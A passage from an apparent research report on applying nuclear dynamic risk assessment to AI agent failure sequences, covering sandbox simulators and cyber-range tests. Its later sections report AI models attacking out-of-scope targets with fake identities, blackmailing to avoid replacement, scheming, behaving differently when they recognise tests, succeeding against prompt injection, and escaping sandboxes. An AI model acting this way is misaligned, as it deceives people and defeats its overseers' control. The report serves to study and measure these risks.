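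In *Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP)*, Andrews, Haskin and Faucett (2017) examined whether the differences persist when water returns to a damaged core. They varied the timing and rate of injection in newer versions of both codes, which developers had revised partly in response to evidence from Fukushima. In *Post-Fukushima Research and Development Strategy for MELCOR*, Albright and Luxat (2021) proposed improvements to MELCOR's models, still mainly for core degradation.

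### Fukushima as a test

Fukushima added three damaged reactors to the full-scale record, and sixteen organisations from eight countries used them to benchmark severe accident codes. *Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (Pellegrini, Dolganov and colleagues, 2015) compared the first results, which came from MAAP, several versions of MELCOR and five other codes.

Unit 1 was the simplest case because there was almost no intervention before the core began to fail. In all the calculations, the water reached the top of the fuel about 3 hours after shutdown, and the times for the first movement of debris were within half an hour of each other. Hydrogen production was similar while the core was intact but diverged afterwards, with totals ranging from about 350 to 1,000 kg. The vessel failed in every calculation, but at different times and in different ways. The crosswalk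 showed the same pattern with fewer codes and teams.

For Unit 2, the calculations disagreed even on whether the vessel had failed. Three predicted that it had, and six predicted that the melt had stayed inside. An event tree would record vessel failure as a yes-or-no outcome, so the entry would depend on which calculation the analyst used.

The measurements were often not enough to settle such questions. In Unit 3, calculations could reproduce the containment pressure acceptably with either an intact or a failed vessel. With an intact vessel, analysts usually only had to assume a reasonable vent size to match the pressure. If they assumed that the melt had escaped and was reacting with the concrete below, which produces a lot of gas, they also had to assume that the containment was leaking. Good agreement with the pressure record is therefore weak evidence of where the fuel went.

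The participants also knew the measurements, so these were not blind predictions. In Unit 2, they all assumed that a flooded room was drawing heat from the containment's water pool, because otherwise the simulated pressure would have risen too fast. In Unit 3, nobody knew how much of the water from the fire engines had reached the reactor, which engineers would have measured in a planned experiment. The participants assumed anything from half of it to less than a tenth.

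Inspecting the debris could provide a better test, because the calculations differ on results such as where the fuel ended up. The benchmark's organisers intended to use data from the decommissioning to validate the codes. Some doubt would remain even then, because a code can predict the debris's location correctly after getting the water flow wrong.

### The effect of the code user

Some of the spread in the benchmark results comes from the people who ran the codes. Five of the teams used MELCOR, but in different versions, and every team was free to change the agreed boundary conditions to fit its own interpretation of the accident. The results mix differences between codes, versions, users and assumptions, so the benchmark cannot isolate the users' share of the spread. To measure that share, several teams would have to model the same accident independently with the same version of one code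 and the same plant data.

The crosswalk shows where a user can influence the result. MELCOR users supply the curve that determines how long hot fuel stands before it collapses, and they set how quickly rubble spreads across the core. They also choose how many layers to divide the fuel into. The crosswalk's MAAP model divided the active fuel into 30 layers, and the MELCOR model divided it into 10. In a dynamic event tree, the driver copies these choices into every branch, so a tree with thousands of branches may still reflect one analyst's view of how fuel collapses.

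### Simulating the operating crew

The crew is the part of a dynamic PRA least constrained by physics, because no conservation law limits what an operator can do. A crew that misreads the plant may switch off working equipment. Siu calls such errors perhaps the most important long-standing gap in the completeness of current PRAs.

ADS-IDAC is an attempt to simulate them. It combines the Accident Dynamics Simulator (ADS), which runs a plant model and builds the event tree, with a model of how a crew handles information, decisions and actions (IDAC). As Coyne (2009), in *A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance*, describes it, the simulated operators go through three stages:

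1. They scan the control panel and filter what they see, so they may miss a reading.
2. They choose a goal and a way of pursuing it, such as following a procedure or relying on their own knowledge. To diagnose the fault, they compare the symptoms with a table of known events.
3. They act, at varying speeds, and may skip a step in the procedure.

The simulated operators' behaviour depends on time pressure, the amount of incoming information and the condition of the plant, as well as fixed traits such as how much an operator relies on memory. The event tree branches where crews might differ, for example in whether they work through a procedure quickly, work through it slowly or skip a step. The plant model then calculates the consequences, which change what the operators see next. UCLA's *ADS-IDAC Overview* presents this feedback as an advantage over static event trees, but it is an advantage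 only if the simulated crews behave enough like real ones.

Coyne checked this with data from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which runs experiments in a simulated control room. Fourteen crews of three licensed operators worked through an easier and a harder version of both a steam generator tube rupture and a total loss of feedwater. Coyne calibrated ADS-IDAC on Halden data, used it to predict what crews would do in the two feedwater scenarios, and compared the predictions with what they did. Coyne then revised the plant and operator models and compared them with the same scenarios again.

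The first comparison is the better test. The second shows how well the model can fit the crews after adjustment, and ONR's rule on tuning would exclude it. Coyne concludes that a fairly small number of branching rules can capture a wide range of differences between crews, which is useful for finding sequences an analyst might have missed. But a tree can include everything the crews did and still assign it the wrong probabilities.

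Fourteen crews are also too few to estimate the probability of a rare error. If none of them makes a particular mistake, its probability could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence and assuming the crews are independent and typical. A PRA may need to distinguish an error probability of 1% from one of 0.1%.

The Halden experiments were also a wider test of human reliability analysis, the part of PRA that estimates the probability of operator errors. The NRC describes a study in which several teams used different methods to predict crew performance in nine actions after a tube rupture and four after a loss of feedwater. A separate group of experts then compared the predictions with the crews' results, which makes it harder to tune a method to the results.

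### Use in US plant decisions

In 2019, Siu wrote that, to his knowledge, the tools from current dynamic PRA research were not supporting decisions about US nuclear plants. This was despite decades of work and continuing support from the Department of Energy, the French utility EDF and Spain's nuclear regulator, among others.

Siu allows for some exceptions. Level 3 analysis of releases is a form of dynamic PRA, and Level 2 can come close to one. Both played a part in early regulatory decisions, including the 1983 decision to let the Indian Point plant keep operating. Siu also counts the safety assessments of underground waste repositories as dynamic PRAs. His statement therefore applies mainly to the newer simulation tools.

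Siu was describing what he knew seven years ago, so his statement cannot establish what regulators accept in 2026. Sandia's later work on MELCOR's models and their uncertainty could make a dynamic PRA more credible, but it does not show that a regulator has relied on one for a decision about a plant.

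## What would a simulator of AI failure sequences have to reproduce?

A simulator of AI failure sequences would mostly have to reproduce the AI model's surroundings: the live systems an agent acts on, the people who respond, and the harm that follows. Analysts can run the real model as often as their budget allows, but they usually cannot run its surroundings. Nuclear analysts need plant codes for a similar reason, since they cannot drive a real reactor to core damage for every branch of a tree.

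### The parts of a sequence

In the earlier example, a coding agent finds an administrator's password and opens a live customer database. What happens next depends on six parts:

| Part | Can analysts run it as it is? | What still needs a model |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Yes, with the same version and settings | Nothing |
| Software that gives it tools and memory | Usually | Faults in outside services |
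| Systems it acts on | Sometimes, as a copy | Live traffic, other companies' systems, harm to customers |
| Safeguards | Yes, if they are software | Nothing, if the inputs are realistic |
| People who respond | Only in drills | Attention and delay on an ordinary night |
| Other agents | Yes, within one organisation | Agents that belong to others |

The first row shows the advantage AI systems have over reactors. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes the result as a tree of texts in which probabilities multiply along each path, so the branch probabilities come from the model itself. But this tree is much finer than a tree of events. The agent could write the command that opens the database in countless ways, and the analyst needs their total probability. The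 practical way to estimate it is to run the model many times from the same point and count how often the agent opens the database.

The model's probabilities also cover only what the model writes. A rollout alternates between the agent's actions and the responses that come back:

P(rollout) = Π P_model(aₜ | hₜ) · P_env(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is the response, and hₜ is everything that happened before. Analysts can sample the first factor from the real AI model. To sample the second, they need either a working copy of the AI's surroundings or a model of them. This second factor is the closest counterpart to F, the physics in a plant code.

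The simulation should include the software around the model, because that software can by itself cause failures that testing the model alone would never produce. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections. In one group of failures, 45% ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the run and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

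Safeguards such as monitors are easy to run but hard to place in the tree. A driver can branch when a pipe reaches a certain pressure, but an agent can fail silently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. *PrefixGuard* (2026) partly solves this by learning a small set of states from recorded runs and giving each state a probability that the run will fail within, say, three more steps. A driver could use those states as branching conditions, although a kind of failure missing from the recordings may not have its own state.

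The engineer's response is harder to reproduce than the monitor's. Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* cites evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear power that experts check less when they work with automation, even highly accurate automation, and become less likely to notice when it fails. If this also applies to on-call engineers, their response depends partly on how reliable the monitor has been in recent months, and a drill they know about would not show this effect.

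Other agents add dependence between failures. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe, partly because agents built on similar models can fail on the same input. If the monitor runs on the same model as the coding agent, the driver cannot multiply their separate failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail.

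Analysts also cannot assume that one agent will correct another. In 72% of the runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, or about 60 of the 95 runs overall, no agent acted on it. A tree would need one branch point for whether a warning appears and another for whether an agent acts on it. These percentages cannot serve as the branch probabilities because every run in the sample failed, so runs in which an agent noticed the warning and recovered are missing.

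### Limits on behaviour

An error in one of RELAP5's closure relations can give the wrong temperature, but the code's equations still conserve mass and energy. No such law restricts what a language model writes. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, contrast the "immutable physics" of engineered systems with the opaque decision rules of AI models, which further training or a new release can change. The contrast is a little too favourable to nuclear plants, since physics does not limit their crews' decisions either.

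Software can limit an agent in a similar way. An agent without a password cannot open the customer database unless it finds another way in. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) recommends running a conventional system with fixed rules alongside the AI component, to take over when the risk rises, much as a reactor's protection system does. Analysts would then need to know less about the AI component. This works best where engineers know a safe action in advance. Stopping a coding agent is usually safe, but may not be if the agent is halfway through moving a database.

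Analysts can also calculate a limit on the risk. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) presents a method that bounds the risk of a policy violation over a whole run. It starts from probabilities for individual facts, such as whether a file is sensitive, and from a formal description of what each tool does. It does not assume that the facts are independent. Suppose a leak requires two conditions, each with probability 0.1. If they are independent, the leak has probability 0.01. If they always occur together, it has probability 0.1, and without further information the bound has to allow for that:

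P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

This could be very useful in a dynamic event tree, where dependence between the agent and its monitor is a serious concern. But the bound is only as reliable as the input probabilities and the tool descriptions. Unlike conservation of energy, permission software can also have flaws that an agent may find and exploit.

### From a small test to deployment

Nuclear engineers use dimensionless numbers to work out which features of an accident a small test facility distorts, but AI analysts have no equivalent for judging how a short test of an agent differs from months of use. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's decisions depend on its accumulated history, so it may behave completely differently after several rounds of interaction. Analysts therefore can't treat a ten-step test as a scaled-down version of a thousand-step task.

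Tests may also understate what a model can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than it will have in use.

Reid and colleagues describe simulation as the main method for testing multi-agent systems before deployment. In the simulations they describe, real agents act in a virtual environment. They acknowledge that fewer tools, short runs and tidy inputs can all make the results misleading, and that a more realistic environment is harder to calibrate to a particular deployment. To correct for this, they estimate the failure rate in deployment as p × n, where p is the rate in simulation and n is a safety factor that is larger for a less trustworthy simulation. For example, two failures in 1,000 runs and a safety factor of 5 would give an estimated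 failure rate of 1% in deployment.

This is better than using the simulated rate unchanged, but it is a weak substitute for a scaling argument. The size of n is a judgement, and if the simulation produces no failures, the estimate is zero for any n. Analysts could avoid the zero estimate by multiplying an upper confidence limit instead. With no failures in 1,000 independent runs, the 95% limit is about 0.3%, which a factor of 5 would raise to 1.5%. A single factor still cannot correct an error that changes direction, as TRAC's error did between small and full-scale tests of emergency coolant bypass. It also cannot add a sequence that the simulation never produced.

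Scaling is straightforward when the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment. Then 10,000 runs without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million runs. For rarer events, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry to estimate the probability of unusual outputs by running the model itself. The paper describes this field as in its infancy. Better sampling would reduce the uncertainty in the first factor in the rollout equation but not in the second.

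Narrow AI components are easier to simulate. For a neural network that reads a temperature, Valiaveedu proposes recording failures separately for ranges such as 70–72, 72–75 and above 75, and fitting a probability distribution to each. If wₖ is the share of operating time in range k and pₖ is the failure probability there, the overall probability is Σ wₖpₖ. Valiaveedu provides a template table but no measured values. The approach is sensible for a thermometer reading because engineers can cover the whole range, but nobody could list such ranges for everything a coding agent might read.

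### Reactions to being tested

Unlike the water in a plant, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Repeating the same test would not remove the resulting error, because the error would affect every run in a similar way.

Not every part of the sequence has this problem. A database or a permission check responds to a given command the same way wherever it runs, and a network that receives only a temperature has little information for recognising a test. The problem probably also matters less for failures caused by a lack of ability, which are the main subject of Reid and colleagues' report. An agent that cannot make sense of a garbled error message in a test is unlikely to do so in real use. In the database example, the concern is greatest when the agent could use the password but has to stay within its permissions.

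### Replacement of the model

A new AI model may make the evidence about its predecessor obsolete. Reid and colleagues say that even rewording an agent's prompt or giving it a new tool in effect creates a different agent to test. They suggest checking whether the results hold when the prompts are reworded without changing their meaning. Stable results would give analysts some reason to trust old evidence after a small change, but little reason to trust it after a change of model.

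Some validation evidence would still apply despite model updates. A company may be able to keep using the same version for a while, and a good copy of its database would remain useful when the next version arrives. Records of how long engineers take to revoke a password might also carry over, although Stein's point about automation suggests that a more reliable agent could make the engineers slower to notice trouble. Validating the surroundings separately from the model would therefore save work.

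Analysts could also run every new model through a standard set of sequences, as RELAP5-3D's developers do with their test suite. This would be less informative than it is for a plant code, because records of an old agent's behaviour do not show what its successor will do in deployment.

### How AI risk methods estimate likelihood

Published methods for AI risk mostly rely on expert judgement where a dynamic event tree would use a simulator. The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues adapts PRA from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors look for hazards in an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace pathways from those hazards to harm in society. They then place the likelihood and severity of each risk in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card. Assessors draw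 on test results when choosing the bands, but no program computes how one event changes the next.

Broad bands are less misleading than a precise figure without data behind it, but they become very wide in long sequences. If the band for each of four steps spans a factor of 10, the product could span a factor of 10,000. A simulator could narrow that range only if its predictions were better than the assessors' judgement.

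*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares practice in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. It defines risk modelling as building scenarios from hazard to harm and estimating how likely and severe each one is. Its toolkit includes event trees, structured expert judgement and Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. The paper argues that most public estimates for AI only measure what a model can do. A capability score is an input to a risk model and leaves out, for example, an attacker's goals and the strength of the target's defences.

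They therefore call for validated mappings from laboratory evaluations to real-world risk. Such a mapping might convert an agent's score on hacking exercises into its chance of entering a certain kind of company network. That would be a real advance, but it would do less than a plant code because it could supply only the probability of one step. A dynamic event tree also requires the state of the agent, the network and the defenders after that step.

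Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that comes closer to an event tree. Analysts choose representative scenarios, divide each into steps, and estimate what the values for each step would be without AI. They then use benchmark results as indirect evidence of how AI changes those values, and combine the steps statistically. Researchers have applied the method to nine models of cyber risk. Its weakest part is probably the inference from benchmark results to real attacks, which is where Touzet and colleagues want validation.

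There is also little data on the other parts of a sequence. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many AI safeguards have no sustained record in real use, and incident databases depend heavily on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attract publicity. Few tests use representative numbers of human participants. Analysts could use incident reports to identify possible sequences for a tree, but the reports are a poor basis for estimating its probabilities.

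### Dynamic event trees for AI agents

No dynamic event tree for a language-model agent appears to have been published by October 2026. The drivers are not the obstacle. Sandia National Laboratories' *ADAPT* page advertises that its driver can handle diverse physical systems, "limited only by availability of appropriate simulators". Specialists in dynamic PRA and AI also meet at the same events. IAPSAM's *Conference Schedule* for a PRA conference in July 2026 lists two sessions on dynamic PRA and three on AI and language models. No session title combines the two subjects, although individual papers might.

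Some work combines dynamic PRA with other kinds of AI. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) addresses machine-learning failures in vehicles that drive in convoy. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) concerns automatic control of reactors, but the simulated system is still a reactor. PRA supplies the component failures and control actions, and a plant code predicts their consequences.

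The nearest match for an AI agent comes from Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*. Their simulator is a Markov chain, in which a system jumps between a few states and the chance of each jump depends only on its present state. The chain has ten states, built from conditions such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. They calculate a risk score for each failure path:

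R = F · Rᵢ · E · S · A / K

F is the frequency of the threat, Rᵢ its reach, E how easily it can succeed, S the severity and A the amplification of the damage. K, the benefit of the safeguards, is the probability of catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them, both taken from the chain.

One of their two cases is a banking agent that processes loan documents. Over 0.75 seconds, K is 1.339 and the probability of catastrophe with safeguards is 0.223, so the probability without safeguards would be about 0.30. In 5,000 simulated runs with varied inputs, the average score was 954,231 and the 95th percentile was about 2.5 times as high. That spread comes from the assumed input ranges and doesn't account for uncertainty about the chain itself.

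Karim and colleagues say that the scores are meant for comparison and are not calibrated to real losses. They leave replacing expert-assigned values with measurements to future work. Even as a comparison, the banking case is hard to interpret, because 0.75 seconds is too short for a person to review anything. They describe it as a narrow slice of a much longer process.

The chain's structure is a bigger problem than its numbers. If the future depends only on the present state, a compromised agent that has just seen an error message has the same future as one that has already tried three passwords. Reid and colleagues' point about accumulated history suggests that these two agents could behave very differently. Adding states would help, but analysts would need data for many more transitions. Running the real model at each step would preserve the history without a list of states, if the simulated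 environment responded to the agent's actions as the real one would.

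## Can test runs in a sandbox serve as the simulator?

Sandbox test runs can serve as the simulator for the parts of a failure sequence that fit inside the sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent uses working tools but is not supposed to reach real systems. In the database example, it would hold copies of the company's code, configuration files and customer database, and the company's own AI model would work on them. Such runs already produce useful counts of what agents do, but they leave out most of the people involved, and some models can detect that they are in a test.

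### Branching from a saved state

RELAP5 has to approximate how fast water turns into steam. A sandbox needs no such approximation where it runs the original software, because its copy of the database deletes a record with the same code as the live one. After a run, analysts can check the database for changed records instead of relying on the agent's account.

A driver could use a sandbox in much the same way as RAVEN uses RELAP-7:

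1. It starts the agent in a fresh copy of the sandbox and watches the logs for a branching condition, such as the first login with the administrator's password.
2. It then stops the agent between two actions and saves the disks and memory of the sandbox's computers, along with everything the agent has read and written so far.
3. For events outside the sandbox, such as how soon the engineer sees an alert, it creates one branch per outcome and assigns each a probability, as it would for a valve.
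4. For the agent's own choices, it starts many runs from the saved state and counts the outcomes.
5. At the end of each run, a script compares the customer records with the originals and marks the run as harm or no harm.

Step 2 is feasible because a language model carries nothing over from one call to the next except the text in its input. That text and the saved state of the computers make a complete restart file, as long as the provider keeps the same version of the model available.

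Suppose the agent opens the customer database in 20 of 1,000 runs. The driver picks ten of those 20 runs at random and starts 100 new runs from the state saved when each one opened the database. If the agent overwrites records in 150 of these 1,000 new runs, the estimated probability of overwriting is 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.003. Without saved states, an analyst would need about 50,000 full runs to see 150 such cases.

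The 150 cases are weaker evidence than 150 independent cases would be, though, because they came from at most ten saved states. If they all came from two of those states, the estimate would depend mainly on how typical those two were. More runs from the same ten states would not fix this, so the driver would have to save more logins.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to read an outcome from the state of a system, although its tools are simulated. In one of its 1,072 scenarios, an agent handles a building permit. The building has passed every inspection according to a summary, but a fire inspection is still pending in the source records. A simulated user presses the agent to hurry. The agent checks the records, ignores what it finds and closes the permit in its third turn. The environment logs a forbidden tool call and a changed state. A language model also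 reads the full record of the run and judges whether the run was unsafe.

Across 12 agents, the judges rated 47.1% of runs unsafe on average. Jia and colleagues designed the scenarios to put agents under pressure, so this figure is a probability of failure given an initiating event. An analyst would have to estimate from other data how often such pressure occurs at work.

### Attacks on simulated networks

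The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges for agents to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

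Full runs like these can correct a serious error in estimates built from single steps. Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which test one skill at a time. If an analyst assumed a 73% success rate for each of the 32 steps and treated them as independent, the chance of finishing would be 0.73³², or about 1 in 24,000. But the steps are probably easier than the expert exercises on average, and an agent that fails at a step can try again. A full run includes both effects, so the analyst doesn't have to model them.

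However, ten runs give only a rough estimate of the completion rate, and the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 10 is about 7% to 65%. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The newer version may be better, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The rate also depends on the token limit, because AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens and Mythos Preview was still making progress up to that limit.

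The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has endpoint protection (software on each computer that looks for attacks) and no deliberately planted route in. In the December results reported by Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

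For 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% interval is about 74% to 100%. A misconfigured router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had intended them to break into those machines first. The interval therefore applies to a network with a faulty router. The router fault is a model-form error, so more runs on the same range would not have corrected it.

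Zero Energy also had no security team or incident responders, which is a big gap for an event tree. In the terms of the blackout example, the range gives the time available, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. The defenders' reaction time has to come from elsewhere, such as drills. An analyst could compare the two times, but an agent that loses its access halfway through, or has to hide, may need much longer or try something else. Without defenders, the range lacks feedback between the two sides, which was also missing when Sandt and colleagues' simulated operators could not affect the plant.

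Cost also limits the size of a tree. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run, 1,000 full runs would cost about $168,000. Starting branches from saved states would cost much less, since the branches would share their early steps.

### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether a model would attack targets outside its assignment, rather than whether it could complete an attack on request. AISI gave the models a cybersecurity exercise and recorded whether they attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. Language models simulated the whole scenario, including the tools' responses, so this was an emulated environment rather than a sandbox with working software.

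Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's actions included creating fake identities to deceive developers and posting comments disputing accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

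The simulation left out real developers, who might have spotted a fake identity, and anyone who could refuse permission. AISI had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. At a real company, the answer would be a branch point, and a clear no might have prevented some of the attacks. The 29.2% is therefore the rate for that one reply, with the filters off.

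OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond the authorised target: 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. Both results can be correct because the scenarios were different. The rankings may differ because OpenAI had trained Astra on situations closer to its own tests than to AISI's. A tree built on OpenAI's test would have no out-of-scope branch for Astra, while one built on AISI's would give that branch a probability of more than a quarter.

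### Realism and the measured failure rate

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) concludes that more realistic environments produce higher rates of unsafe behaviour. It reviews 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and sorts them by realism, among other features. In 34 of them, agents use real or made-up tool interfaces in isolation, which the paper calls "sandboxed". Four run real tools in isolated containers, one uses live websites, and in one a language model writes the tools' responses.

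The main evidence is a comparison of two benchmarks. In OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers, agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to. In ToolEmu, which emulates the tools, the figure was 23.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that agents can seem safe in simple environments because they lack the ability to do harm there.

That explanation is plausible, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. The 23.9% figure is for the safest agent in ToolEmu, while 50–86% is a range. The benchmarks also use different tasks and scoring methods and appeared two years apart, any of which could explain the difference.

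Li and colleagues also ran the same 12 models on four benchmarks, which removes one of the differences. Two of the benchmarks test prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Both score by fixed rules and give agents a limited set of tools. In AgentDojo, which runs in containers, the attacks succeeded 40–100% of the time, depending on the model. In InjecAgent, which does not, they never succeeded against ten of the models and succeeded 2% and 42% of the time against the other two.

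This is a much better comparison, but the tasks and the wording of the attacks still differ. The AgentDojo results are also odd, because every attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded there, while none did in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is real because the pattern held across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But a scoring error common to all the workplaces would produce an equally consistent pattern. They calculated the attack rate as 1 minus a security score, so reading that score the wrong way round would make a perfect defence appear as a 100% attack rate.

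A direct test would run the same tasks, with the same models and scoring, in a simple environment and a realistic one. Some experiments come close by changing a single feature. Hopman and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, studied scheming, in which an agent covertly works against its overseers. Removing one tool lowered the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. In Jia and colleagues' tests, a prompt that stressed the limits of the agent's authority reduced unsafe behaviour in most categories.

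These results are better evidence that details affect the rate than that realism always raises it. An analyst building a sandbox could change a branch probability by a factor of 20 by leaving out one tool that seemed irrelevant, and may have no way to tell in advance which tool matters.

### When the model recognises the test

A model can recognise a test from small clues, such as a company with no history, unusually tidy files or an automated reply to every question. In April 2026, AISI reported on a test in which its engineers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their research platform. Despite the engineers' initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

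A model that can recognise a test may not do so unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both prompted and unprompted recognition in four models that act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. A model that recognises a test only when asked is less of a problem, because nobody asks in an ordinary run.

Two studies from 2025 link a model's recognition that it is being tested to its behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it, and told it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was in a test. This is only a correlation, since the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.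 In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues reported causal evidence that awareness of being tested makes covert misbehaviour less common.

The evidence from the 2026 tests of Astra is weaker. AISI names the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its supply-chain results, and OpenAI's system card for the model lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. Both organisations warn that behaviour may have changed, but they don't give a measurement of how much.

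Recognizing the test could also push the rate up. Although a model that expects a grade may behave better than usual, one that believes its targets are simulated may attack them more freely than real ones, which would make the 29.2% too high. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded that Astra might also attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

If q is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, the measured rate is a mixture:

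r_test = q · r_aware + (1 − q) · r_unaware

As an invented example, suppose the model recognises the test in 60% of runs. It attacks in 5% of those runs and in 25% of the others. The measured attack rate is then 13%, about half the 25% that the company would see in deployment if the model took every situation there as real. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test would help a little, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

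Saved states make this worse because if the agent has concluded that it is in a test when the driver saves its history, every branch from that state starts with the same conclusion. A few early clues could then affect a large part of the tree. The driver could reduce the problem by checking the history for signs that the agent has recognized the test before saving a state, but it would miss any recognition the agent had not written down.

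### Leaks from the sandbox

In several tests in 2026, AI models reached systems outside their sandboxes. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach by agents that had broken out of an internal OpenAI evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations because a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's models, which had internet access by mistake, broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in their exercise.

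AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents created fake GitHub accounts and sent deceptive emails to real people. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they had not escaped. According to OpenAI, the access was meant to let them download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising, given the open connection and the disabled filters.

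AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This is safer, but it removes tools and information a real attacker would have, so the results may understate what the models can do. With the internet on, the simulation includes systems and people that the driver can't save or reset. If an agent emails a software developer in one branch and the driver then restarts from an earlier state, the email is still in the developer's inbox, and the reply may arrive in a different branch.

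## Can a learned model of the environment serve as the simulator?

A learned model can imitate simple, well-recorded software over short runs, but it is not yet reliable enough to determine how a failure sequence ends. In current tests, such models often predict a tool's message correctly but get the resulting system state wrong. In a dynamic event tree, that state determines whether a sequence counts as harm.

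### Two kinds of learned simulator

A learned simulator predicts the environment's responses (the factor P_env in the rollout equation), whereas a sandbox runs the original software to produce them. In an emulated environment, such as AISI's supply-chain test, a general-purpose language model writes the responses from a description of the tools. A world model is trained on recorded transitions to predict the next state or observation from the present state and an action.

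Suppose the coding agent, now inside the customer database, issues a command to delete every customer who has not logged in since 2020. One invented step might look like this:

| | Prompted language model | Trained world model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The code of the delete command, the current state (12,000 customers, 340 log entries) and the agent's command | The first observation, all actions and responses so far, and the agent's command |
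| Predicted observation | "1,150 customers deleted" | "1,150 customers deleted" |
| Updated state | 10,850 customers, 341 log entries | No separate record: the response joins the history, and the model has to infer the state from it at the next step |

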